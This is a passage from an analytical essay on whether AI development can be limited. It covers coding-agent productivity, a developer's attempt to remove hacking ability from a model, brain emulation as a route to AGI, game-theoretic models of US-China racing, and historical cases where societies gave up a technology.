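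A coding agent is a general model that a customer may use for only one job, so revenue from coding agents doesn't prove that each buyer needs generality. The seller may gain most from generality, because it can train one model and sell it to programmers, lawyers and students. That would still be a strong reason to build general models, and narrow ones would have to be much better or cheaper to compete.

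High revenue also doesn't mean equally high output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, downloads did not rise to match. A gap this large can arise because coding is only part of the work. For example, if a release takes a team 100 hours, 36 of them spent coding, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the coding takes 13 hours and the whole release 77. The team can then make 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the other work would still take 64 hours, so the team could make only 56% more releases.

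This evidence can support either side. Someone who wants to stop can say that firms have gained much less from AI than its sales suggest, and so would lose less under a limit. Todd notes that there have been no large effects on employment or GDP either. Someone who thinks nobody will stop can answer that the other 64 hours are now the obvious thing to automate. That work includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code and finding people who want the result, which call for broader abilities than coding does. If AI can learn to do those jobs, the second argument is stronger. But the flat downloads suggest that releases may lag partly because customers already have as much software as they want. To the extent that's true, more automation won't help much.

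If progress stopped tomorrow, You and Bye think, AI companies' revenue would almost certainly keep rising for a while as more people adopted existing models. A halt that applied to every company would therefore reduce hoped-for future profits more than current ones. But investors have paid for the prospect of those profits and would resist losing it.

### Removing one dangerous ability

If customers insist on general models, a government might still ask developers to leave out the most dangerous abilities. This would be close to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment. The Chinese company Moonshot tried a version of it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5%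 to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

The removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it took away only about a sixth of the improvement over the older model. The rest probably came from the model getting better at programming in general. Someone who understands a program well enough to repair it can often work out how to break it, and Moonshot couldn't remove that understanding without ruining the model for the programmers it wanted as customers.

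One test of one model can't establish how well the method works in general. Removing the material more thoroughly might have had a larger effect, and some dangerous knowledge, such as the details of a particular weapon, may be easier to separate from the rest. Moonshot also published the weights in November, so anyone with enough skill and computing power could try to train the missing material back in.

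Still, the result suggests that a government would struggle to hold down hacking ability while letting general ability rise. The new model was far better at hacking than the old one even after Moonshot had tried to make it worse. To keep it near 33%, Moonshot would probably have had to limit its programming ability, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

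## Whether brain research opens a second route

Governments that wanted to stop short of general AI would probably start with the companies that train large models. They would leave brain research alone, because people fund it hoping to treat diseases such as dementia or to learn how the brain works. Some people who doubt that anyone can stop AI therefore see neuroscience as a second route to general AI, one that would stay open after a ban closed the first.

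The claim about funding is hard to dispute. The US National Institutes of Health supported a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. The European Union put roughly €1 billion into its Human Brain Project over a decade. A treaty on AI would give neither funder much reason to stop funding brain research.

It is less clear how the results would lead to general AI. Researchers might copy a whole brain into a computer without understanding how it thinks, or they might discover how the brain learns and write a program that learns the same way. The brain also shows that general intelligence can run on about 20 watts. At that rate, thirty years of thinking takes about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, which a single Nvidia H100 chip uses in ten months at full power. General intelligence therefore doesn't physically require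 large data centres, though the brain's efficiency doesn't show how to build it without them.

### Copying a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, was for years the main reference on whole brain emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed progress since then in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. By their definition, an emulation must match both what happens inside the brain and what the animal does. Language models also reproduce some human behaviour, as Schons remarks in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, but they don't use the brain's architecture.

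Researchers first stain a brain with heavy metals, cut it into thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain has 139,255 neurons and took 33 person-years to correct, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map to date, which covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord. That map has 166,700 neurons, according to *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026).

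A mouse has about 70 million neurons. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated what mapping them all would take, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts the cost per neuron at about $16,000 in 1986 and projects that it will fall to about $1 by 2030. The last column of the table applies that projected price to each brain.

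| Brain | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | Whole map at $1 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | All of it | $140,000 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with 120,000 neurons | $70 million |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | $86 billion |

The projection may be too hopeful, since $70 million is much less than Wellcome's estimate for just imaging a mouse brain. To bring the cost down to $70 million, researchers would need both cheaper microscopy and software that makes far fewer mistakes.

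After mapping the wiring, researchers have to infer how the cells behave. A connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not how strong or fast those connections are, or how easily each neuron fires. Mineault describes a 2024 model by Shiu and colleagues that gave every neuron the same properties and scaled all the connections by a single number, which they found by trial and error. The model still produced some simple behaviours.

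Others use machine learning to fill the gaps. One team connected the fly's wiring to a simulated body with 96 leg muscles. When the researchers prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, the neurons that carry commands from the brain showed activity like that in living flies, as 许 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*.

The last step is to run the simulation, and hardware is no longer the main problem. The mouse cortex simulation ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. But nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, so the simulation can't be a copy of any particular mouse's. Zanichelli and colleagues think the main barrier is a lack of good experimental data, since nobody has recorded the activity of an entire brain neuron by neuron. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* adds that the ability to map a brain's wiring is getting further ahead of the ability to record its activity.

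Lifelike behaviour is easily mistaken for successful emulation. In March 2026, Eon Systems showed a simulated fly walking and grooming itself under the control of a copied connectome. A few months later, in *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the creature walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, so the walking came from the training and was not evidence of a faithful emulation. Mineault reviewed the many fly demonstrations posted online in September and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly.

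Zanichelli and colleagues think that faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons may be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars, but a human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. AI is advancing so fast that an emulated person is very unlikely to be the first general AI. An emulation project would be hard to hide, since it would need rooms full of microscopes for years and probably a supercomputer afterwards.

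### What emulation research might give away

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom worried that people who set out to emulate a brain might never finish, but could learn enough along the way to build AI that borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any person's character or values. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* also objects to the research more than to its goal, since it treats a finished emulation as a mostly safe form of AGI.

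Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that AGI might come before emulation, but they write that emulation research "does not necessarily accelerate AGI research very much". They offer two analogies. It is much easier to learn the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it can carry passengers. If brains are like birds in this respect, researchers will understand intelligence before they can copy it, and Bostrom is right to worry. But a person who knows nothing about architecture can still build a sturdy house by copying an existing one. If brains are more like houses, an emulation could work even if its makers didn't understand how it thinks.

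So far, the fly research fits the second analogy better. Eon's simulated fly can't learn or form memories because its connections don't change with experience, and learning is what AI developers would most like to understand. Mineault also notes that a fly's wiring accounts for much of what it does, while learning matters far more in the mammalian cortex. Researchers can therefore learn little about how people learn from the animal they can emulate best.

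This may change when researchers try to emulate a mouse that remembers things, because they will have to work out how its neurons change. Brain emulation and ordinary AI could also merge. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik suggests that ordinary AI methods might fill the gaps if crude emulations leave out important details of the cells. But fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation, so its direct effect on AI is probably small for now.

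### What AI has taken from the brain so far

The oldest ideas in modern AI come partly from biology. The artificial neurons of the 1940s were simplified models of brain cells, and early networks for recognising images imitated the layers of the visual system. Reinforcement learning came partly from the study of how animals respond to rewards.

Recent neuroscience has contributed much less to the leading models of 2026. Engineers developed the transformer to process text, and most of the progress since has come from better training methods and more computing power. Developers train these networks by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* points out that biological networks can't do this the way computers do. AI is probably helping neuroscience more than the reverse at the moment, since researchers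 depend on computer vision to trace neurons through millions of images.

This record counts against the idea that steady progress in neuroscience will lead to steady progress in AI. It is less informative about a sudden discovery, which the most worrying version of the second route depends on.

### A brain in a basement

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that learns the way brains do, expects such a discovery. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become superintelligent but that a much simpler kind of AI will.

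Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex. He thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units, and that it starts out knowing almost nothing. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit in the genome, which holds about 750 megabytes of information. A language model with 7 billion weights is many times larger. Yet people with the same brain design, unmodified, went from living on the savannah to inventing farming, computers and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex does this, and there are dozens of conflicting theories. Byrnes infers that an important algorithm has yet to be discovered.

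He thinks that human-level AI of this kind could run, and even learn from scratch, on something like one gaming graphics card. Training it would take a thousandth of the compute used to train the language models of 2022. He guesses that once the method began to do anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of work, partly because developers who got stuck could look for help in 100,000 existing papers about the brain. He puts AGI 5 to 25 years away.

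One objection is that somebody should have found such a valuable algorithm by now, since neuroscience is an old field. Byrnes replied that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a million-dollar prize. A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. The example still supports his point that an idea can go undiscovered for a very long time. But it also suggests that existing AI could find his algorithm, whereas he expected language models to remain only useful research tools.

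A related objection comes from AI engineering. Developers have tried several alternatives to the transformer, and the best match it but do not do much better. This may mean that all these designs have reached the same limit and that only scale helps. Another reader of the essay replied that the limit could come from the general approach these designs share, in which case it would not be evidence about the brain's approach.

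Byrnes may also be wrong that there is one algorithm. The genome has room for twenty separate algorithms, each hard to discover, and if the brain works that way, progress would be gradual. Or the cortex may do roughly what a transformer does, building a model of the world by making predictions, while the important differences lie in older parts of the brain. General AI might then be a language model with some additions, and it would still need a data centre.

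His case against language models has weakened since he published it. He wrote that their power comes from imitating human text, which limits them to existing human knowledge. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 went well beyond that limit. His view of the cortex could still be right, since a more efficient method could exist even if language models also work. But AI development is now less likely to have to wait for that method.

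### What this would do to limits on hardware

If Byrnes is right about compute, a limit based on chips would fail. A thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022 is about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval for a run of that size, but it would also let people keep 16 H100 chips outside the inspected data centres, and those could finish the run in two weeks. To prevent this, governments would have to track gaming computers. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups worldwide could train such a system, and he thinks knowing where every giant data centre is would help only slightly.

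The treaty would work better if less extreme estimates are right. A commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated that a human brain does roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP of computation in a lifetime, which would have cost about $200,000 in 2025. The 16 chips would take seven months to do that much computation. Developing a new method usually takes many attempts, so a hidden group would make slow progress unless small experiments were enough to guide it, as Byrnes believes they would be.

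Going from human level to far beyond it may also take much more compute. Byrnes compares his imagined AI to AlphaZero, which needed little extra work to go from skilled to superhuman play. A reply to the essay estimates that this step takes 30 to 300 times more compute in Go. If the same were true of general intelligence, a system that reached human level with 3 × 10²³ FLOP would need at least 9 × 10²⁴ to become strongly superhuman, which would take the 16 chips about 17 years. The treaty might then delay superintelligence even if it failed to prevent human-level AI, although human-level AI could use the time to look for more efficient methods.

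The treaty would also restrict research, which would matter more if building advanced AI depended less on chips. But the specialists whom Scher and colleagues want governments to watch mostly work on today's models. Byrnes expects the dangerous work to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results, and he considers regulating them so unlikely that it isn't worth discussing. Governments would find it even harder to restrict the neuroscience, since a paper about memory may be as useful for treating dementia as for designing an AI. They also couldn't withdraw papers that are already published.

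Nobody has yet shown that a brain-like algorithm can compete with a large language model, so the possibility that one could is a weak reason to give up on limiting chips. It would become a stronger reason after a limit took effect, because investors and ambitious researchers would have much more to gain from methods that need few chips. Byrnes already sees signs of this. Researchers who want to replace language models with something more powerful can present their work as safer, and he fears that campaigns against language models will help them do it.

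## Whether rivals can rationally hold back

Inspectors can enforce a limit only if governments adopt one, and some people think no sensible government would. In a 2024 essay that reportedly influenced American policy circles, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that governments that took the dangers of AGI seriously would also see that a country a few months behind might stay behind forever. He called any arms-control arrangement at that stage "extremely unstable" because either side could easily break out of it.

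Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes alongside Aschenbrenner, thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same action. A country can build a bomb without using it, and its enemies don't attack for fear of retaliation. But a country that chose not to build a superintelligence, he argues, would have nothing to retaliate with.

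Both arguments are about incentives. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to show what they assume.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). In the dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray, although both would be better off if both stayed silent. If AI development is like this, the United States and China would each prefer that neither race, but both race anyway. Each would have little reason to trust the other's promise to stop, because either side would gain by breaking its promise.

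A trust game differs only in that each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In the usual story, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Neither wants to abandon the stag, but a hunter who suspects that the other is about to leave will go after a rabbit first. Hunting the stag together and chasing rabbits separately are both stable, since neither hunter gains by changing course alone. A treaty in a trust game has to convince each side that the other will hold back, but it doesn't have to make either side act against its own interests.

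Abraham and colleagues determine which game two equal countries are in by comparing the benefit of racing with its dangers. Suppose that racing against a careful rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%, and that coming first is worth 10 and coming second 2. Before counting its dangers, racing then raises the country's expected payoff by 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected loss from those dangers is below 2.4, and in a trust game if it is higher.

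*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* puts the same point in terms of the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10% chance of it is enough to turn the dilemma into a trust game. If it would be 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough. Ash had put the threshold "well north of 50%", which would require losing control to be no worse than winning is good. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a country can't lose to a rival that it knows is holding back. The fear of losing does matter once the country is unsure whether its rival will hold back.

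### Why more rivals and more knowledge can raise the risk

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the safety level that team chose.

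A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 minus the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The other variables are the number of teams, how much they know, and how widely their ability varies. When ability varies little, cutting safety is the easiest way to get ahead.

The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from their formulas when enmity is 1 and ability ranges from 0 to 2.

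| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's ability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals usually raise the risk because a team's own recklessness harms it only if it wins. With five equal teams, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so cutting safety is less likely to harm it, while the extra speed is as useful as it would be with fewer rivals.

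Knowing how capable the teams are raises the risk because teams can then tell when a gamble is worth taking. A team that doesn't know where it stands picks a moderate level of safety, but if it learns that it is weak, it has little chance of winning without cutting corners. If every team's ability is public, the leader can be careful when it is far ahead but has to take risks too when a rival is close behind.

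However, extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. Full knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity and the range of ability are both low.

This doesn't necessarily count against inspections, which a trust game needs, because an inspector can report that a country has kept to a limit without revealing how good its researchers are. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. In their model, teams can't agree to stop, and none regards a disaster as worse than losing. Both assumptions make racing look better than it may be.

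### Four possible worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues drop the second assumption. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a catastrophe can be worse than any defeat. Anthony Aguirre is a co-author, so the model comes partly from someone who already wants limits. Two states each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause, and four variables determine what is in their interest:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
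- The winner's advantage runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control, *C*, compares a catastrophe with a safe win. If *C* is 2, the catastrophe is twice as bad as the win is good.
- Technological uncertainty is doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and what it would take. The more there is, the less a lead or a sprint guarantees.

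Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. The median researcher often puts the chance of human extinction at around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale. This makes 15% a reasonable guess.

Depending on the variables, the states end up in one of four worlds. In Preemption, both race, even if they expect it to end badly. In Trust, it is stable for both states to race and also for both to pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the state behind it races to catch up. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The table applies the formulas in the paper's appendix. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's effective capability, so a leader ahead by 0.2 would probably stay ahead even if it paused.

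| Situation | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes all | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| The same, with twice the uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | None | Above 2.2 |
| Equal states, winner's advantage 0.7 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | None | Above 5.9 |
| Small lead (gap 0.075), winner takes all | Below 2.5 | 2.5 to 5.3 | None | Above 5.3 |
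| Clear lead (gap 0.2), winner takes all | Below 1.35 | None | 1.35 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A state with a clear lead loses little by being cautious, but its rival has reason to race. If both pause at a gap of 0.2, the state behind has a 12% chance of winning. Racing while the leader pauses would raise that chance to 38%, so the state behind will pause only if it greatly fears a catastrophe.

Roussel and colleagues describe a pause as a temporary halt, but in these formulas a pausing state goes on developing AI, only more carefully. A pausing leader with that lead still beats a racing rival 62% of the time, and when both states pause, one of them still wins. The results therefore support Amodei's pacing at least as well as they support a treaty that stops development for decades. They don't apply to relinquishment at all, because no state in the model gives up superintelligence for good.

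### A worked example

A simpler case, not taken from the paper, shows how the worlds arise. Two equal states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0.3 and a catastrophe minus *C*. Each state that races adds an independent 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that races alone always wins, and two states that make the same choice are equally likely to win.

| Choices | A state's expected payoff | *C* = 1 | *C* = 1.5 | *C* = 2 |
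|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | (1 + 0.3) / 2 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| It races alone | 0.85 × 1 − 0.15*C* | 0.700 | 0.625 | 0.550 |
| Both race | 0.7225 × 0.65 − 0.2775*C* | 0.192 | 0.053 | −0.085 |
| It pauses alone | 0.85 × 0.3 − 0.15*C* | 0.105 | 0.030 | −0.045 |

The 0.7225 is the chance that neither racer causes a catastrophe, 0.85 × 0.85.

When *C* is below about 1.33, racing is a state's better reply whether its rival pauses or races. At a *C* of 1, for example, racing yields 0.700 against 0.650 for pausing if the rival pauses, and 0.192 against 0.105 if the rival races, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is between about 1.33 and 1.68, the states are in a trust game. Each does better by matching its rival, so both pausing and both racing are stable. When *C* is above about 1.68, pausing is the better reply to either choice.

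A stable pause can still require a lot of trust. At a *C* of 1.35, where the states are barely inside the trust game, a state should pause only if it is at least 94% sure that its rival will, so a little suspicion is enough to restart the race. The required confidence falls to 48% at 1.5 and 21% at 1.6.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the trust game covers a much wider range, from 1.6 to 8.9 for equal states. Only the winner's recklessness matters in that model, so a state that joins a race already under way doesn't add to the danger. In the illustration, a second racer nearly doubles the danger, which gives a frightened state more reason to stay out.

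The result also depends heavily on the 15% risk from racing. If that risk were only 1%, racing would be the best choice whatever rivals did, as long as *C* was below about 34.

### What the models leave out

A government acts on the risk it perceives, which may be far from the actual one. Roussel and colleagues recognise this and argue that the perceived risk is rising, citing open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the founding of AI safety institutes. These are good evidence that governments have heard of the danger, but weak evidence that they would give up an advantage to avoid it, since founding a safety institute is a much smaller sacrifice.

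Rivals may also judge the risks differently. Suppose that in the worked example one state puts *C* at 2 and the other puts it at 1. The second races whatever the first does, and the first pauses. The more worried state therefore does worse, which gives a government some reason to hide how worried it is.

A state's choices can also reflect its leaders' political and personal interests. Roussel and colleagues note that an American government has to win elections, which favours policies that pay off within four years. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that, for someone in power, getting superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Such a person might accept a risk that would be terrible for the country.

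Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide their companies' choices, but in the United States, companies build the frontier models and answer to investors. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, however many people a catastrophe harms, while a company that falls behind may lose customers and funding within months. A company therefore has less to lose than its country if control is lost, and waiting would hurt it sooner. Having several such companies makes the problem worse, by the reasoning of Armstrong and colleagues. Binding them all by law, as Amodei proposes, would fix much of this.

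Finally, real states choose repeatedly whether to race. In a repeated version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let countries earn returns from AI until somebody builds AGI. Two countries can then sustain caution by each threatening to race forever if the other races, provided they expect AGI to take a long time and they earn more when both are careful than when both race. Mutual caution might earn them more if racing mostly makes them outbid each other for chips. But a country that races alone may earn more in the meantime, because customers pay for the best models, and this makes caution harder to sustain. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that risks that build up on the way to AGI could create conditions for cooperation.

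### The case against racing

A government might race to build superintelligence in the hope of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other country. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing for this reason is self-defeating. If superintelligence offers that much power, a race for it could start a great-power war, leave nobody in control of the AI, or destroy democracy in the country that wins.

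In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) develop the argument in steps, adjusting the payoffs as they go. They intend only the ranking of the payoffs to matter.

| Step | Neither races | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
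| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the last is a trust game.

Better alignment research would directly solve only one of the dangers, an AI that pursues the wrong goals. People might also misuse an obedient AI, a frightened rival might start a war to stop the project, and rapid change might overwhelm institutions or gradually take decisions away from people. A race would also increase the risk of nuclear war. For example, AI that could locate missiles and submarines might tempt a country to strike first, or make its enemy fear that it would.

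A race would undermine safety research as well. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour also do little for a developer that can't risk stopping when a model fails them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of an AI race would dominate, because it might need to be many generations ahead of its rivals. Spies can steal weights, rivals can learn from a leading model's answers, and a country that saw itself losing might sabotage or bomb the data centres. Even a sudden burst of self-improvement might not help the leader, since it would make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI.

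Their payoffs are less convincing than their arguments. The second step lowers the payoff for a race between two countries but leaves the payoff for a lone racer at 4, although a lone racer can also lose control of its AI. If they had lowered both, the dangers alone might have turned the dilemma into a trust game. Instead, the last step creates the trust game by raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. This assumes that cooperation would work, which people who favour racing doubt.

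They leave open whether a country should race if it is certain its rival will. They reply that such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a country that races gives its rival a reason to do the same. In mid-2025 they thought there was no race to AGI yet, because governments were investing little in frontier models and many models had public weights.

A country could also try to stop its rival by force. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a deterrence system in which each state threatens to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence. This would answer Ash, because the retaliation would come before anyone had finished. But a state might attack the wrong data centre, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the system to work only until better methods make large data centres unnecessary. They think that it deserves study and that cooperation is safer.

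In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens rather than try to win the AGI race or restrict its pace.

### How a leader could reassure its rivals

A rival that expects the winner to crush it has a strong reason to race, or even to attack first. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The restraint they describe would limit how the United States uses its AI but wouldn't require it to stop building AI.

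A plain promise is easy to make, so a rival has little reason to believe it. A signal is more credible if an aggressive country would be unwilling to send it. Patell and Guest find that many familiar signals fail this test. Money spent now, or in fixed instalments later, is gone whatever the country does next, so an aggressive country would gladly spend it, wait until it was dominant and then attack. A public promise works better because breaking it would damage the country's reputation, but a country that dominated the world might no longer care about that.

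They are somewhat more hopeful about costs that a country recovers if it behaves well. The United States, for example, could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word. But the assets would have to be worth more than world domination, and sums that are huge today might seem trivial after an AI boom. New leaders could also take over, or power could change the current ones.

The surest method would be to make aggression impossible. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty, or build them without the abilities such an attack would need. But nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably, and a rival would have to verify that no secret system existed. Even a peaceful AI might invent things that people could use as weapons.

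Patell and Guest think it would be very hard to reassure anyone if the United States were certain to gain overwhelming power. But rivals are probably unsure whether such power is possible, whether the United States would get it and whether it would use it against them. If a rival puts each of these at 50%, assuming the earlier ones are true, it would estimate a 12.5% chance of disaster for itself. If diplomacy and partial safeguards lowered its estimate that the United States would use the power against it to 25%, the total would fall to about 6%, which might be low enough to prevent a war.

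Washington would have to offer these assurances even though companies build the models. Chinese military researchers, for instance, treated the achievements of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo as an extension of American state power.

In Roussel and colleagues' terms, reassurance lowers the winner's advantage. For equal states, reducing that advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable, from 1.6 to 0.8. Reassurance would not reduce the danger of losing control, so both sides would still need a reason to be careful.

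### What the gap between the United States and China implies

A two-player model is a fair simplification for now. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the United States and China as far ahead of everyone else. But the two are far from equal in hardware. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that a site in Inner Mongolia, probably among China's largest, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips (90% range 36,000 to 141,000). That is around 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

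National figures are similar. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, and their share had fallen. China is building power stations quickly, and Yew and Wen think this could help it narrow the gap (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, 2026). But its main problem is chips. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia and think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030 (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026).

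Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, which don't count as Chinese property. According to a South China Morning Post report cited by Avdeev (2026) in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, this remote access is equivalent to a million H100s in 2026, nearly as much as Colossus 2, and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast may be out of date. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* that Washington and American AI companies moved in November to block rented chips, smuggled chips and the use of American models' answers for training. He estimates the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six.

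The lead in models is much shorter than the lead in hardware suggests. If methods improve threefold a year, making up for a fourteenfold shortage of chips would take more than two years.

Whether nine months is a large lead depends on what the leader wants to do with it. In the model, a lead is clear if it is bigger than what the other side could gain by skipping precautions. If we roughly treat the lead as time and precautions take 90 days, the United States has a clear lead and can take them without falling behind, whatever China does. China would keep racing unless it rated the harm from losing control above about 4 on the model's scale. This case, called Subversion, is close to what Amodei proposes.

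If the precautions take 18 months, the lead covers only half that time. The states are then in the table's small-lead row, where both race unless each puts the cost above 2.5. China would therefore join a long pause only if it put the cost that high.

The United States could make agreement easier by narrowing its lead over China. Exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The threshold for a mutual pause falls from 2.5 to 1.6 when the rivals are equal. But the United States would lose the lead that allows it to be cautious.

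Reassuring China could achieve about as much without the United States giving up its lead. If China believed that the winner's advantage was 0.7 instead of 1, the cost at which it would join a mutual pause would fall from 2.5 to about 1.5. But China would be hard to convince while the United States is restricting its access to chips.

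## Profitable technologies that societies have held back

Game theory can show when it would be rational to hold back, but not how often people do it, so both sides turn to history. The sceptics' main historical claim comes from Sotala and Yampolskiy, who know of no general, multi-use technology like AGI that people have given up for good. Their critics have found many cases of restraint, though few involve a technology as general as AI.

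### McKibben's five examples

Bill McKibben, writing mainly about genetic engineering, gave five examples of societies giving up a technology. He said that Japan banned firearms, that China renounced seafaring in the 1400s, and that Western countries had more recently abandoned DDT, CFCs and genetically modified crops. Sotala and Yampolskiy point to Japan's later wars and the substitutes for DDT and CFCs, and reply that China now has a navy and that modified crops are widely used in the United States.

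These replies show that the restraint was temporary or partial, or required little sacrifice, but even temporary restraint can last a long time. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), puts the Japanese ban at 250 years.

China and Japan could safely stop because no rival within reach was strong enough to take advantage. That changed in the nineteenth century, when Britain defeated China at sea and American warships forced Japan to open its ports. A country that stopped AI development alone would have much less time before a rival could exploit the pause, since the American lead over China may be only nine months.

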